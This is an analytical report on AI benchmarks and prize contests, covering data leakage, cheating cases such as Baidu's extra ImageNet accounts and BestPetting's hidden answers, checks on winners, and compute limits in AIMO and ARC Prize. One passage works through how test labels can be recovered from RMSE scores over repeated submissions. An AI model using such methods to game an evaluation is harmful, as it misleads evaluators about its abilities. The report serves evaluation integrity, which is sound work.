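Some benchmarks regularly add new questions instead of freezing the entries. LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench does the same with GitHub issues. LiveBench covers a wider range of subjects. It adds questions every week from sources such as news reports and research papers, and keeps the newest ones private.

These tests can include commercial models, which makes them more useful than the K Prize for following the best systems. Researchers can also run them on a new model within days of its release. Because each question has a date, researchers can compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training data ends, a comparison the K Prize result lacks.

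Benchmarks that collect recent questions offer weaker protection against leaks than the K Prize did. Sculley and colleagues point out that even very recent questions come from public sources, so a model may have seen them. A company can also keep training its model while the benchmark collects questions, whereas K Prize teams could not change anything after 12 March. Testing a commercial model also exposes the questions to the company that owns it, as happens with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles.

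Sculley and colleagues count SWE-bench among the refreshed benchmarks because its creators' method can gather new issues indefinitely. The method can do this, but the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified stayed the same while companies reported scores on them for a year and a half, so those scores lacked the protection that new problems would have given.

### What fresh issues cost

Fresh issues take a lot of work to prepare. Each one needs a working copy of the project as it stood before the repair, with the right versions of the other software it depends on, so that the tests can run. Someone also has to check that the report contains enough information and that the tests accept any reasonable repair. SWE-bench Verified still contained dozens of faulty problems after human checks. If about 16% of the issues in a new collection had faulty tests, as OpenAI's audit implies for SWE-bench Verified,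 even a system that repaired every bug correctly might miss the 90% needed for the K Prize.

With 120 issues and no wrong repairs, a score of 7.5% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The organisers could reduce this error by collecting issues for longer, but the entries would be older when the results came out. In the first round, four months passed between the deadline and the announcement of the winning score, and any open-weight model released in that time was too late to enter.

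Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because each round has its own issues. If the next winner scored 15%, twice the first winner's result, some of the gain might come from easier issues. The organisers could check by running the first winner's program on the new issues. If it scored 10%, the real improvement would be from 10% to 15%. This check is easy in a contest that freezes its entries and requires open models, since the old program still works and nobody can withdraw the model it uses.

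## Leaked data, cheating and the checks on winners

The K Prize collected its test data after entries had closed, so no entrant could have the answers. Most contests use data that already exist, and entrants sometimes find the answers. The organisers may have accidentally left clues in the data, a fault known as data leakage, or an entrant may break the rules. In other cases, the entrant hid nothing but disagrees with the organisers about what the rules allowed.

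### Clues in the patient numbers

In 2008, the annual data-mining contest KDD Cup was about detecting breast cancer in X-ray images. Siemens supplied data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Its software had picked out 102,294 suspicious spots in their images and described each with 117 measurements. In the first task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. In the second, they listed as many healthy patients as possible, and any patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry.

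A team of researchers, most of them at IBM, won both tasks. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) reports that the team plotted the cases against the patients' identification numbers, which should have been unrelated to the disease, and found that the numbers predicted cancer.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
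| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The organisers later explained they had combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases. The numbers apparently showed which batch a patient came from.

Adding the patient number helped only a little in the first task, raising the score in the team's own tests from 0.0834 to 0.0882. It was decisive in the second task. Without the numbers, the team's models usually put a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so names. With them, the models listed about 1,100 names before including a patient with cancer, and the team submitted a list of 1,020. A hospital with its own numbering system could not have used this method.

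Deleting the patient numbers would not have fixed the data. Perlich and colleagues took only the harmless spots and tested whether the 117 measurements could predict a patient's group. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random case from the group above a random case from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest-numbered group and 0.75 for the highest. Any entrant's model could therefore have learned to recognise a patient's group, and so the likely cancer rate, even if the entrant never looked at the patient numbers. The team concluded that everyone's scores were probably too high.

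The same researchers found another leak that year in a contest to predict which hospital patients had pneumonia. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, report that the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes, which were the answers, from the records. Patients with no other diagnosis were left with empty records, so an empty record suggested pneumonia. The leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up scored 0.83. The winning team scored 0.88, and it got the same result without telling its software about the leak, because the software found the pattern by itself.

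A sudden jump in a score can expose this kind of fault. The team's model had an AUC of 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated each number as a separate category, which let it single out the empty records. Rosset and colleagues say such a large gain from a small change should raise suspicion. They recommend preventing leaks by using only information recorded before the moment of prediction. In the pneumonia contest, that would have meant using each patient's record as it stood before the diagnosis, which the organisers could not reconstruct because the records had no precise dates.

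### Looking up the answers on Flickr

Data can also leak when the original is public. In a Kaggle contest that ended in January 2011, entrants received 7.2 million links between 1.1 million anonymous members of a social network. They had to judge which of another 8,960 links were real, half of them having been invented. During the contest, entrants learned on the forum that the network was the photo-sharing site Flickr.

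Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe how they won in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*. Arvind Narayanan had already helped re-identify Netflix subscribers. The team downloaded its own copy of much of Flickr's network and matched it to the contest data, starting with the most popular members. Of the 30 members with the most incoming links in the contest data, 27 were also in the top 30 of the team's copy. The team compared how much these members' followers overlapped and matched ten of the members by eye.

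A program then worked outwards from those ten. It compared the already identified neighbours of an anonymous member and a Flickr user to decide whether the two were the same person. If each had six such neighbours and four were the same, the similarity was 4/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67. In its first stage, the program accepted a match only if the pair had at least four shared neighbours, a similarity of at least 0.5 and a clear lead over the next-best candidate.

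Once the program had identified the people at both ends of a test link, the team could look up whether the link existed on Flickr. It answered 57% of the test links this way, with 98.7% accuracy. For another 18.7%, the program had several candidates for at least one of the people, but none of the possible pairs had a link on Flickr, so the team answered that the link was invented. The team used an ordinary prediction system only for the remaining 24.3%, and trained that system on test links whose answers the team had already found.

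The entry finished first of 119 with an AUC of 0.981. The runners-up used only ordinary prediction and reached 0.969, which better reflects what the methods of the time could do. When Narayanan and colleagues had a clear lead, they told the organisers what they had done and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the method and noted its novelty.

### Baidu's extra submissions

The ImageNet challenge, in which systems recognise objects in photographs, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. On 19 May 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around the limit by creating several accounts. Two weeks later it identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions were made in five days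 in March.

The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May and told the team three days later. They said the team's results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. AIwire (2015) reports that Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed the scientist Ren Wu. Wu denied that the team had broken any rules, although an earlier message in Wu's name had apologised for exceeding the limit.

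Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, narrowly ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error of such a score is about 0.07 percentage points. If a team makes 200 equally good submissions with independent random errors, the best will look about 0.18 points better than it is, compared with 0.15 points for the permitted 48. Picking the luckiest result from the extra submissions therefore explains only about 0.03 points of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google.

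The extra submissions could have helped more by guiding development. The organisers pointed out that a team with so many test results can use them to decide which methods to pursue, while its rivals must rely on their own validation data. Nobody can work out afterwards how much this improved Baidu's system.

### Eight accounts in one day

An entrant in a $10,000 contest to predict solar radiation made a similar accusation in May 2026. *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), a post on the contest platform Zindi, alleges that eight accounts appeared on one day, each used its full allowance of ten submissions, and all got similar, very good scores. Zindi later listed the contest as under code review, which does not by itself show that anyone cheated.

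The post explains why many accounts would be useful when the score is RMSE, the measure used in the Netflix Prize. Suppose a team changes a single prediction from a to a + δ and leaves the rest alone. If the true value is y, the sum of squared errors changes by

δ² + 2δ(a − y)

The team knows a and δ and can calculate the change from its two scores, so it can solve for y. For example, suppose a team has an RMSE of 50 on 1,000 public test values. If it raises one prediction from 400 to 500 and the RMSE rises to 50.04, the sum of squared errors has gone from 2,500,000 to about 2,504,000. Then 4,000 = 10,000 + 200(400 − y), so y = 430.

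An entrant who learned one answer per submission would uncover the answers slowly, even with 80 submissions a day. Using the scores to weight whole models is more efficient, and the BigChaos team did this within Netflix's limit of one submission a day. The same calculation is cheating if someone uses extra accounts to get around such a limit.

### Hidden answers in a winning program

A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize in a 2019 Kaggle contest by putting test answers directly into its program. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, wanted to predict how quickly animals would find homes, and planned to use the winning system to improve the animals' online profiles.

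Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use. VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that he found the winning team had obtained the test answers, probably by collecting data from the adoption site or Kaggle, and stored them in encoded form. The program decoded them through a long chain of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It used a true answer for only one pet in ten, so that the score would not look too good.

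Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 without the stored answers and finished around 100th. VICE gives its actual score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. The contest scored entries by comparing their squared errors with those expected by chance, so correcting a random tenth of the predictions would remove about a tenth of the error and raise the score to only about 0.48. To reach 0.912, the program would have needed true answers for about 85% of the pets. One of the two reported figures is probably wrong or refers to different data.

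Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its highest-ranked users, whom it considered the main culprit. Pleskov apologised, promised to return the prize money and lost a job at the software company H2O.ai. Pleskov wrote that the motive had been ranking points, not money.

### A dispute over faces from YouTube

In 2020 the team All Faces Are Real lost first place in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, although it had not hidden anything. Facebook (now Meta) had offered $1 million for programs that could tell real videos from ones in which software had altered a face. Kaggle hosted the contest, which drew 2,114 participants.

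The rules of the Deepfake Detection Challenge allowed outside data if an entrant announced it on the contest forum before the deadline and everyone could get it free. The team All Faces Are Real used a public collection of faces from Flickr and made another from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020) reports that after the contest, Facebook asked the team for permission from the individuals in its data. The team had none and no way to identify them. Facebook and Kaggle told the team that it had met the rule on outside data but broken the one on the documents winners must supply.

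Facebook had some reason to be strict. Whoever uploads a video can license the recording, but the people in it may never have agreed to let anyone train software on their faces. But the organisers should have said this while the contest was running. Selim Seferbekov, who received first place after the removal, had asked on the forum how they would check outside data. Another of Seferbekov's questions, about YouTube videos, went unanswered for three months. The losers had little recourse, because the rules limited any claim to an entrant's own expenses, up to ten dollars.

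Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) still lists All Faces Are Real in seventh place, presumably for another of its submissions. The contest used log loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the right answer. Seferbekov scored 0.428 and the team's seventh-place entry scored 0.445, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 65% and 64%. A dispute over permissions therefore mattered much more than the differences in skill.

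The decision changed who was paid, but the removed entry was still just as good at detecting deepfakes. A score from a forbidden but honest source of data can still help show what AI can do. The BestPetting score was uninformative because the stored answers would be useless for any new pet.

*DFGC 2022* (2022), a later contest, avoided much of the problem with a simpler rule that let teams in its detection track train on any public data except the contest's own.

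### From top score to payment

Organisers can check a leading entry in several ways before they pay, most commonly by running the program themselves on data the team has never seen. Facebook used 10,000 new videos for this in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) gives the time limit as 90 hours on one graphics processor, or about 32 seconds a video, though most programs needed about 10 hours in total. An entry by Facebook's own researchers, who were ineligible for a prize, is missing from the final leaderboard because of run-time problems during this evaluation.

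New data can change the ranking even when nobody has cheated. In Facebook's deepfake detection competition, the best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, but the winner scored 65.18% on new videos, some of which Facebook had deliberately made harder. The five prizewinners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

A 2026 deepfake contest used new data and gave entrants the unlabelled test images for only 24 hours, which left little time to label them by hand or train on them (Hopf and Timofte, 2026). The organisers then ran the best entries on a second, private test set, where a system overfitted to the first would do worse.

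Some organisers also examine how a team trained its system. *DFGC 2022* required its ten leading teams to submit their programs, and the organisers checked the training code before naming the top three. Organisers can also interview teams, because a team that built its own system should be able to explain its choices and failed attempts. But an interview might not have exposed BestPetting, because the team could have described its genuine system, which was good enough for about 100th place.

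Rivals are often better able than the organisers to spot a problem. The PetFinder and Zindi accusations both came from other entrants, who knew which scores were plausible. The Hutter Prize draws on this knowledge by allowing 30 days for public comment before it makes an award. In the PetFinder contest, outsiders had little chance to object until nine months later, because winners had to license their code as open source but did not have to publish it. Minixhofer called this a loophole that even contest hosts misunderstand.

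The table compares the checks in six contests. The right-hand column gives one problem that each could have missed.

| Contest | Check on the leading entries | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize, 2009 | Netflix reviewed the source code and a description of the method | Training on re-identified test ratings |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2020 | Facebook ran the programs on new videos and reviewed outside data | A rule that entrants understood differently |
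| DFGC, 2022 | Organisers ran the programs on private data and checked the training code | Training code that differs from what the team really used |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge, 2023 | Organisers retrained the top ten models in each track | Leaked questions in the training data |
| Deepfake contest, 2026 | 24-hour test, then a second private test | Forbidden data that helps on both tests |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Offline run on private puzzles, public code and a technical review | Leaked puzzle answers hidden in a model's parameters |

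None of these checks would catch leakage like that in KDD Cup 2008, where the winners did not cheat and the fault was in the data. To find it, the organisers would have had to test the winning program on patients from another hospital.

### What a second run proves

Running a program again shows that it produces the claimed score within the contest's limits. This rules out a handwritten file of answers and catches a program that needs more time or an internet connection. It does not show how the team made the program. BestPetting's entry would have got the same high score every time Kaggle ran it on the same pets.

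Running the program on new data is a much stronger test, because stored answers don't help with new questions. This works best when the organisers have enough new data to tell a real drop in score from chance. If a program gets 70% on the original 50 problems and 64% on a fresh 50, the team may have cheated, or it may have been less lucky the second time.

Reading the code helps less than it once did, because a team can hide answers in a model's parameters instead. Narayanan and colleagues warned of this in 2011. They expected Netflix's review to catch an entry that relied only on re-identified ratings. But a team could have used re-identified test ratings to train one part of a large ensemble and gain the last fraction of a point, and the code would have looked normal.

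Modern models have far more room to store leaked answers. An ARC answer grid has at most 900 cells with ten possible colours, so it fits in about 375 bytes. The answers to 120 puzzles with one test grid each would fit in 45 KB. A model with four billion parameters, like NVIDIA's 2025 winner, takes up 8 GB at two bytes per parameter. That is nearly 180,000 times as much, so nobody could find the answers by looking through the parameters.

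Retraining from scratch would close part of this gap. If the organisers start with the published base model, use the team's stated data and code, and get a similar score, they know that the stated method works and that the team did not need anything undisclosed. The organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge could do this because each model took at most a day to train on one graphics processor.

Repeating the winning team's training would be expensive for most other contests, and it would still leave some doubt. Organisers cannot retrain the base model, so they have to trust the company that made it. Training also involves chance, so a second attempt will give a slightly different model, and the organisers must decide how large a drop in score is suspicious. If the team's data contain the test answers, retraining will reproduce the inflated score, so someone also has to search the data for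 test questions, including reworded ones.

### Publishing the code before the score

ARC Prize relies heavily on openness. Under its 2026 rules, a team must release its code before it receives its official private score. Whatever the team wrote itself must carry a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Third-party software may have more conditions, but its licence must at least allow public sharing.

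Because teams have to publish before they know whether they have won, those that narrowly miss a prize also release their methods, and other people can inspect a winning program before the organisers pay. Later entrants can also build on the working code. NVIDIA's winning 2025 entry extended a system that the ARChitects had published the year before, and in 2026 Case and Danger could add their own solver to NVIDIA's.

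MindsAI got the best score of 2024, 55.5%, but did not release its code, so ARC Prize (2024) declared it ineligible for a prize under the rule. The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. The private test had 100 puzzles, so MindsAI had solved about two more than the winner.

MindsAI's score is still credible, because its program ran under the same conditions as everyone else's. But outsiders could not check how the team had trained it or learn from the method. The organisers admitted that their incentives did not suit start-ups. A start-up's code may be its main asset, and investors might pay far more for it than the contest would. According to ARC Prize's results page, MindsAI came third in 2025, released its work and received $5,000.

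The rule keeps out companies that sell access to closed models, but also people whose employers own their code and teams that depend on software they have no right to share. It also makes it harder for a team with a modest chance of winning to decide whether to enter. In 2026, a 20% chance of the $75,000 first prize was worth $15,000 on average, and the team had to reveal its secrets whether or not it won.

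Even so, four teams passed 85% in 2026, and Faisal reports that all the winning programs are public and can run offline. Open publication therefore does not prevent high scores. It is unknown how much higher the best score would have been without the publication rule. MindsAI left a result on the leaderboard in 2024, but there is no score for teams that never entered.

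## What an offline, compute-limited score measures

An entry to ARC Prize or AIMO must run offline on hardware the organisers choose and finish within a few hours. Running offline protects the hidden questions, which a connected program could copy to its owner or send to a company that might train its next model on them. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize lets an agent play the hidden games only in a separate run that starts when the entrant submits it, and Kaggle disables the internet in every session that uses a graphics processor. An offline program also can't call a commercial model, so nobody can win by paying for the most calls.

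The limits on hardware and time allow every entry the same amount of computation while it runs. They also make a result easier to repeat, since the organisers can keep the program and its model and run them again on the same kind of machine, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model accessed over the internet.

Most of these limits apply only to the scored run. The LLM Efficiency Challenge and Parameter Golf also restricted training, but a team in AIMO or ARC Prize can use as much compute as it likes beforehand.

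### Budgets for the run and for training

AIMO's second round allowed five hours on four L4 GPUs for 50 problems, which is 20 GPU-hours in total or 24 GPU-minutes per problem. NVIDIA's Nemotron system had no such limit at the 2026 IMO. Moshkov and colleagues report that it used 4,800 GPU-hours, of which 1,464 went to finding the six proofs it submitted. The rest of the search produced nothing better before the deadline. The submitted proofs took an average of 244 GPU-hours per problem, about 610 times the AIMO allowance, without adjusting for Nemotron's faster chips or the harder task of writing proofs. The problem that needed the least compute took 11.7 GPU-hours, or 29 times the allowance.

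| Run | Total GPU-hours | Problems | Per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO, second round (L4) | 20 | 50 | 24 GPU-minutes |
| AIMO, third round (H100) | 5 | 50 | 6 GPU-minutes |
| ARC Prize 2025 (L4) | 48 | 240 | 12 GPU-minutes |
| Nemotron at the IMO (GB200) | 1,464 | 6 | 244 GPU-hours |

The contest limit worked out at about 21 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives it as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, but the $50 had to cover both the semi-private and the private puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, a program had 12 hours on four L4 GPUs for all 240. ARC Prize gives a similar figure, 20 cents a task, for the 2025 winner.

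None of these figures includes training. The technical report describes 2.3 million synthetic puzzles made before the program ran. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending thousands of dollars on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini Pro to write example programs for training a small open model. Even $2,000 would pay for 40 contest runs at $50. Under the offline rule, entrants can't use commercial models during the contest run, but they can use them beforehand to help train the model they submit.

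Training can quickly use far more computing than a scored run. One stage of Nemotron's training used 1,088 GPUs, which at full use would take about 80 minutes to use 1,464 GPU-hours. Limiting only the run encourages teams to do as much work as possible in advance, which favours teams with their own large computers.

A tight compute limit also rewards work on speed. For the second AIMO round, Moshkov and colleagues stored their model's parameters in eight bits instead of 16 and added a small network that predicted several words ahead for the main model to check. In their tests on four L4 GPUs, these changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens a second with little effect on accuracy. Going down to four bits cut the score on one mathematics exam from 83% to 73%. A score under a tight limit therefore partly measures this kind of engineering, which matters to anyone who pays to use a model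 but has little to do with mathematics.

### Twenty-one runs of one program

Nitarach used an allowance of 42 submissions to AIMO's third round for an experiment. The basic program had gpt-oss-120b attempt each problem eight times with the same instructions. Nitarach reports that 21 runs of the unchanged program scored from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

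The other runs used different instructions, models, and temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its next word). The basic program used a temperature of 1.0.

| Change | Score | Difference from 39.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of instructions, five attempts with the original | 40 | +0.7 |
| Four sets, three attempts with the original | 40 | +0.7 |
| Four sets, two attempts with each | 38 | −1.3 |
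| Try small cases first | 37 | −2.3 |
| Work backwards | 39 | −0.3 |
| Identify the type of problem first | 36 | −3.3 |
| Write equations before code | 39 | −0.3 |
| Write code first (three runs) | 37.7 | −1.6 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38 | −1.3 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 | +0.7 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 37 | −2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts (three runs) | 31.0 | −8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 | −13.3 |
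| Qwen3.5-35B, 16 attempts | 23 | −16.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B, three attempts | 23 | −16.3 |

Noise can easily mislead an entrant. The first run with the code-first instructions scored 41, which looked like an improvement, but the next two scored 38 and 34.

Two of the three mixtures of instructions scored above the basic program's average, so the scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that mixing instructions makes the program worse and that more mixing does more harm. The standard error of the difference between one new run and the average of 21 old ones is 1.7 × √(1 + 1/21), or about 1.7 problems. Every change to the instructions or temperature that was tested with a single run scored within two standard errors of that average. The experiment makes a large gain from any of these changes unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain of one problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting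 a gain that small, Nitarach would have needed about 45 runs of each version, and AIMO allowed one submission a day.

The reason Nitarach gives for the failure is also doubtful. Voting works best when attempts make different mistakes. If the errors of N attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so at ρ = 0.3 eight attempts count as 2.6. Nitarach hoped that varied instructions would lower ρ, then estimated it separately for each problem and found that it was already negative in all 19 cases. But the estimate could not have come out any other way. If v of the N attempts are right and p = v/N, the formula is

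ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

and this simplifies to −1/(N − 1). With eight attempts it gives −0.14 whether one attempt was right or seven. It therefore says nothing about whether the model repeats its mistakes.

The differences between models are much too large to be noise. With eight attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b solved about eight fewer problems than gpt-oss-120b did with the same number. Giving gpt-oss-20b 32 attempts lowered its score further, because each attempt had less time. Nemotron-Super was at a disadvantage with only three attempts per problem, but gpt-oss-120b scored 36 in a run with three.

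Nitarach also estimates that the program lost about six points by choosing wrong answers when it had found right ones. That is the gap between its average score and 45.5, the number of problems that the organisers found gpt-oss-120b could solve at least once in 20 attempts. The program's best run was only 3.5 points short of that number. Neither gap measures only the points lost to bad choices, because the program made eight attempts instead of 20, and the organisers' figure is for the private problems.

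The 21 runs also show how much scores vary from run to run. All of them used the same problems, so the variation came from the program and the machine. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.9 problems for a score of 39.3 out of 50, which also includes chance in the organisers' choice of problems. Comparing the variance across runs (1.7²) with the variance from the formula (2.9²) suggests that about a third of the total comes from the run itself. Nitarach attributes some of the run-to-run variation to shared hardware. A slower machine completes fewer attempts before a deadline, so the same program can score lower.

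### The team or the model

If many teams use the same open-weight model, their scores may reflect the model more than the teams' own work. Suppose 1,000 teams each submitted Nitarach's basic program once. If the scores were normally distributed, the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or nearly 45. The top score on the actual leaderboard in April was 46. The normal curve may overestimate the best score, because the 21 runs strayed further below the average than above it. But entrants could also submit many times, which would raise the best score. Luck could therefore account for much of the gap between an ordinary entry and the top one.

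Teams had more influence in the second round, when NVIDIA trained its own version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had also trained a Qwen model of that size to reason. On three sets of competition problems, NVIDIA's contest model solved 74%, 58% and 51% on a single attempt, compared with 66%, 48% and 40% for DeepSeek's. This advantage came from NVIDIA's data and training and is separate from anything the team gained by managing time or voting.

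Choosing a model is also a skill, especially under a tight compute limit. For the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize supplied a ready-made agent built around gpt-oss-120b. It warned that the model was slow on the permitted processor and advised entrants to save it for decisions that needed it. Tufa Labs won with a Qwen model less than a quarter the size of gpt-oss-120b.

Organisers could separate a team's contribution from the model's by running a simple program of their own with the most popular open model, perhaps 20 times, and publishing its average score. A team's lead over that average would measure its work more fairly than its total score. In AIMO's third round, a score of 42 would have been a lead of less than three problems over a program anyone could copy.

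### Efficiency and the cost curve

ARC Prize defends its limits by arguing that efficiency is part of intelligence. With unlimited time, a program could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying every possible rule, and few people would call that intelligent. Suppose a solver knows 30 basic operations on a grid and tests 1,000 combinations a second. It can try all 27,000 sequences of three operations in 27 seconds, but the 729 million sequences of six would take more than eight days. A solver that finds a six-step rule within a few minutes must have some way of ignoring most of the possibilities. Because the puzzles that programs solved in the 2020 contest were vulnerable to brute force, ARC Prize removed them from its test sets.

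This is a good argument for measuring the resources a system uses, but the contest limits the wrong resource for Chollet's purposes. *Navigating ARC-AGI* explains that earlier practice counts against a system under Chollet's definition, yet the contest limit doesn't count training on 2.3 million synthetic puzzles. CompressARC, the tiny network in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), needs no earlier practice but takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. The 2025 contest allowed 12 minutes per puzzle, so CompressARC would have run out of time unless it worked on several puzzles at once.

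A cost figure can include training as well as answering the puzzles, as the 67 cents in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* does. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but its cost is more informative than the 20 cents a task for a model whose training is left out.

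Price is also a poor way to compare machines with people. People have the ability Chollet wanted to test, but Weights & Biases' *Arc Prize unveils ARC AGI 2* (2025) puts the cost of a human panel at $17 a task, about 40 times the 42-cent limit.

The case against a fixed limit is that a system's score usually depends on how much is spent running it, and a contest records the score at only one level of spending. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 a task and 88% at about $20,000. A limit of $1,000 a task would have ruled out the higher-scoring run, and a limit of $100 would have ruled out both.

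The choice of compute limit can also decide which system wins. Suppose that at 40 cents a task, system A scores 30% and system B scores 20%, and that each tenfold increase in budget adds 4 points to A's score and 15 to B's. A wins at 40 cents, but B leads by 50% to 38% at $40. Organisers base the limit on what they can afford and what hardware Kaggle has, not on anything about intelligence, and both their budgets and the hardware change. ARC Prize doubled the computing allowance in 2025, so an unchanged program might have scored differently that year.

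How much a compute limit affects scores depends on how much systems improve with more computing. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that allowed commercial models and 1,000 times the computing budget, and its scores rose at about the same pace as those in the contest. That result suggested the limit made little difference, but within weeks the o3 preview was able to use a much larger budget to reach a much higher score.

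### AlexNot, at a fraction of a cent

AlexNot, which Case and Danger built in 2026, uses no neural network and is a useful test of both arguments. It costs $0.000035 a puzzle, so $50 would pay for about 1.4 million puzzles. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or 13.33%. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, solved 24% of the private puzzles at about 5,700 times the cost per puzzle.

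If efficiency is part of intelligence, AlexNot deserves a great deal of credit for this. It gets none, because the contest ranks entries by score alone, whether they cost a thousandth of a cent or use the full budget. Dividing the score by the cost wouldn't fix this, because a program that solved one easy puzzle almost for free would then beat everything else. The contest limit excludes expensive methods, but the winner may be the least efficient of the entries that meet it.

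AlexNot also shows how much the result depends on where the limit is set. With a budget of a hundredth of a cent per puzzle, it could finish the test, while NVARC could barely start. At 20 cents, NVARC wins comfortably. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot because its developers could see the public puzzles, but a difference of a few points would not change the order at either budget.

AlexNot's low cost per puzzle also leaves out the work that Case and Danger put into it beforehand. They gave it hand-written routines for recognising patterns, based on the same basic ideas about objects and counting that Chollet assumed. In doing so, they did by hand some of what NVARC's developers did with synthetic puzzles and graphics processors, which the cost per puzzle also excludes. Chollet's definition would count both contributions as prior knowledge.

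The contest limit made AlexNot valuable as part of a larger system. On Kaggle's machines it runs through all 240 puzzles in under five minutes, less than 1% of a 12-hour run, which leaves nearly all the time for NVARC. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 percentage points above NVARC's winning score, although the two scores come from different puzzles. Running AlexNot, NVARC and the combination on the same puzzles at several budgets would show how much AlexNot's symbolic search adds and at what budget each system takes the lead.

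## Frontier models outside the contests

The leading AI companies rarely enter prize competitions, so organisers have had to find other ways to compare frontier models with the winning entries. The most basic obstacle is offline evaluation, which would require a company to give the organiser its model's parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models secret. The model would also have to fit on the contest's hardware. To collect a prize from ARC Prize, the company would have to publish its work and let anyone use it free of charge.

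The prizes are too small to change this calculation. ARC Prize tests commercial models only from companies whose model services bring in more than $10 million a month. Even a company at that minimum takes in $700,000, the largest ARC-AGI-3 prize, in about two days. Testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games once cost $26,098, more than the $25,000 first prize of 2025.

Companies can also get the publicity without entering. ARC Prize (2025) notes that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC scores in documents released with their models that year. ARC Prize runs these tests through the companies' own services, so the models' parameters stay private. Some AI companies donate to ARC Prize, which says the money does not influence its testing.

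NVIDIA is the main exception. It won the second AIMO round and ARC Prize 2025, and released its work both times. It sells processors that run AI models, so it can profit when people use its free models. OpenAI and Google have taken part indirectly, because entrants built systems on their open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Gemma.

### Olympiad problems

In 2025 AIMO and OpenAI compared a preview version of OpenAI's o3 with the two best second-round entries, and with all the entrants combined, on the same 50 problems. o3 did far better than NVIDIA's winning entry, but it also had much more computing power, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the model itself.

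A combined score for all entrants can also mislead if it counts every problem that at least one team solved. Suppose 1,000 programs each have an independent 0.5% chance of solving a hard problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Such a score measures what open systems can solve collectively, which can be more than any one program could have submitted.

ICML's *AIMO Remarks*, the summary of a 2025 conference talk, reported that open models were rapidly catching up with closed ones on tasks where researchers agreed on the right benchmark. On other mathematical tasks, both kinds of model had similar weaknesses.

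The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a comparison with no limit on computing power. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its own closed model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI gave its model two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Willison quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they had not built the model specifically for the olympiad.

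The official olympiad graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that OpenAI had in effect awarded itself the medal, but thought the performance was probably real, even if stricter judges might have put it slightly below gold. OpenAI's 35 points exactly met that year's gold-medal cutoff, so with one point fewer it would have missed the medal, but this would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the model's ability.

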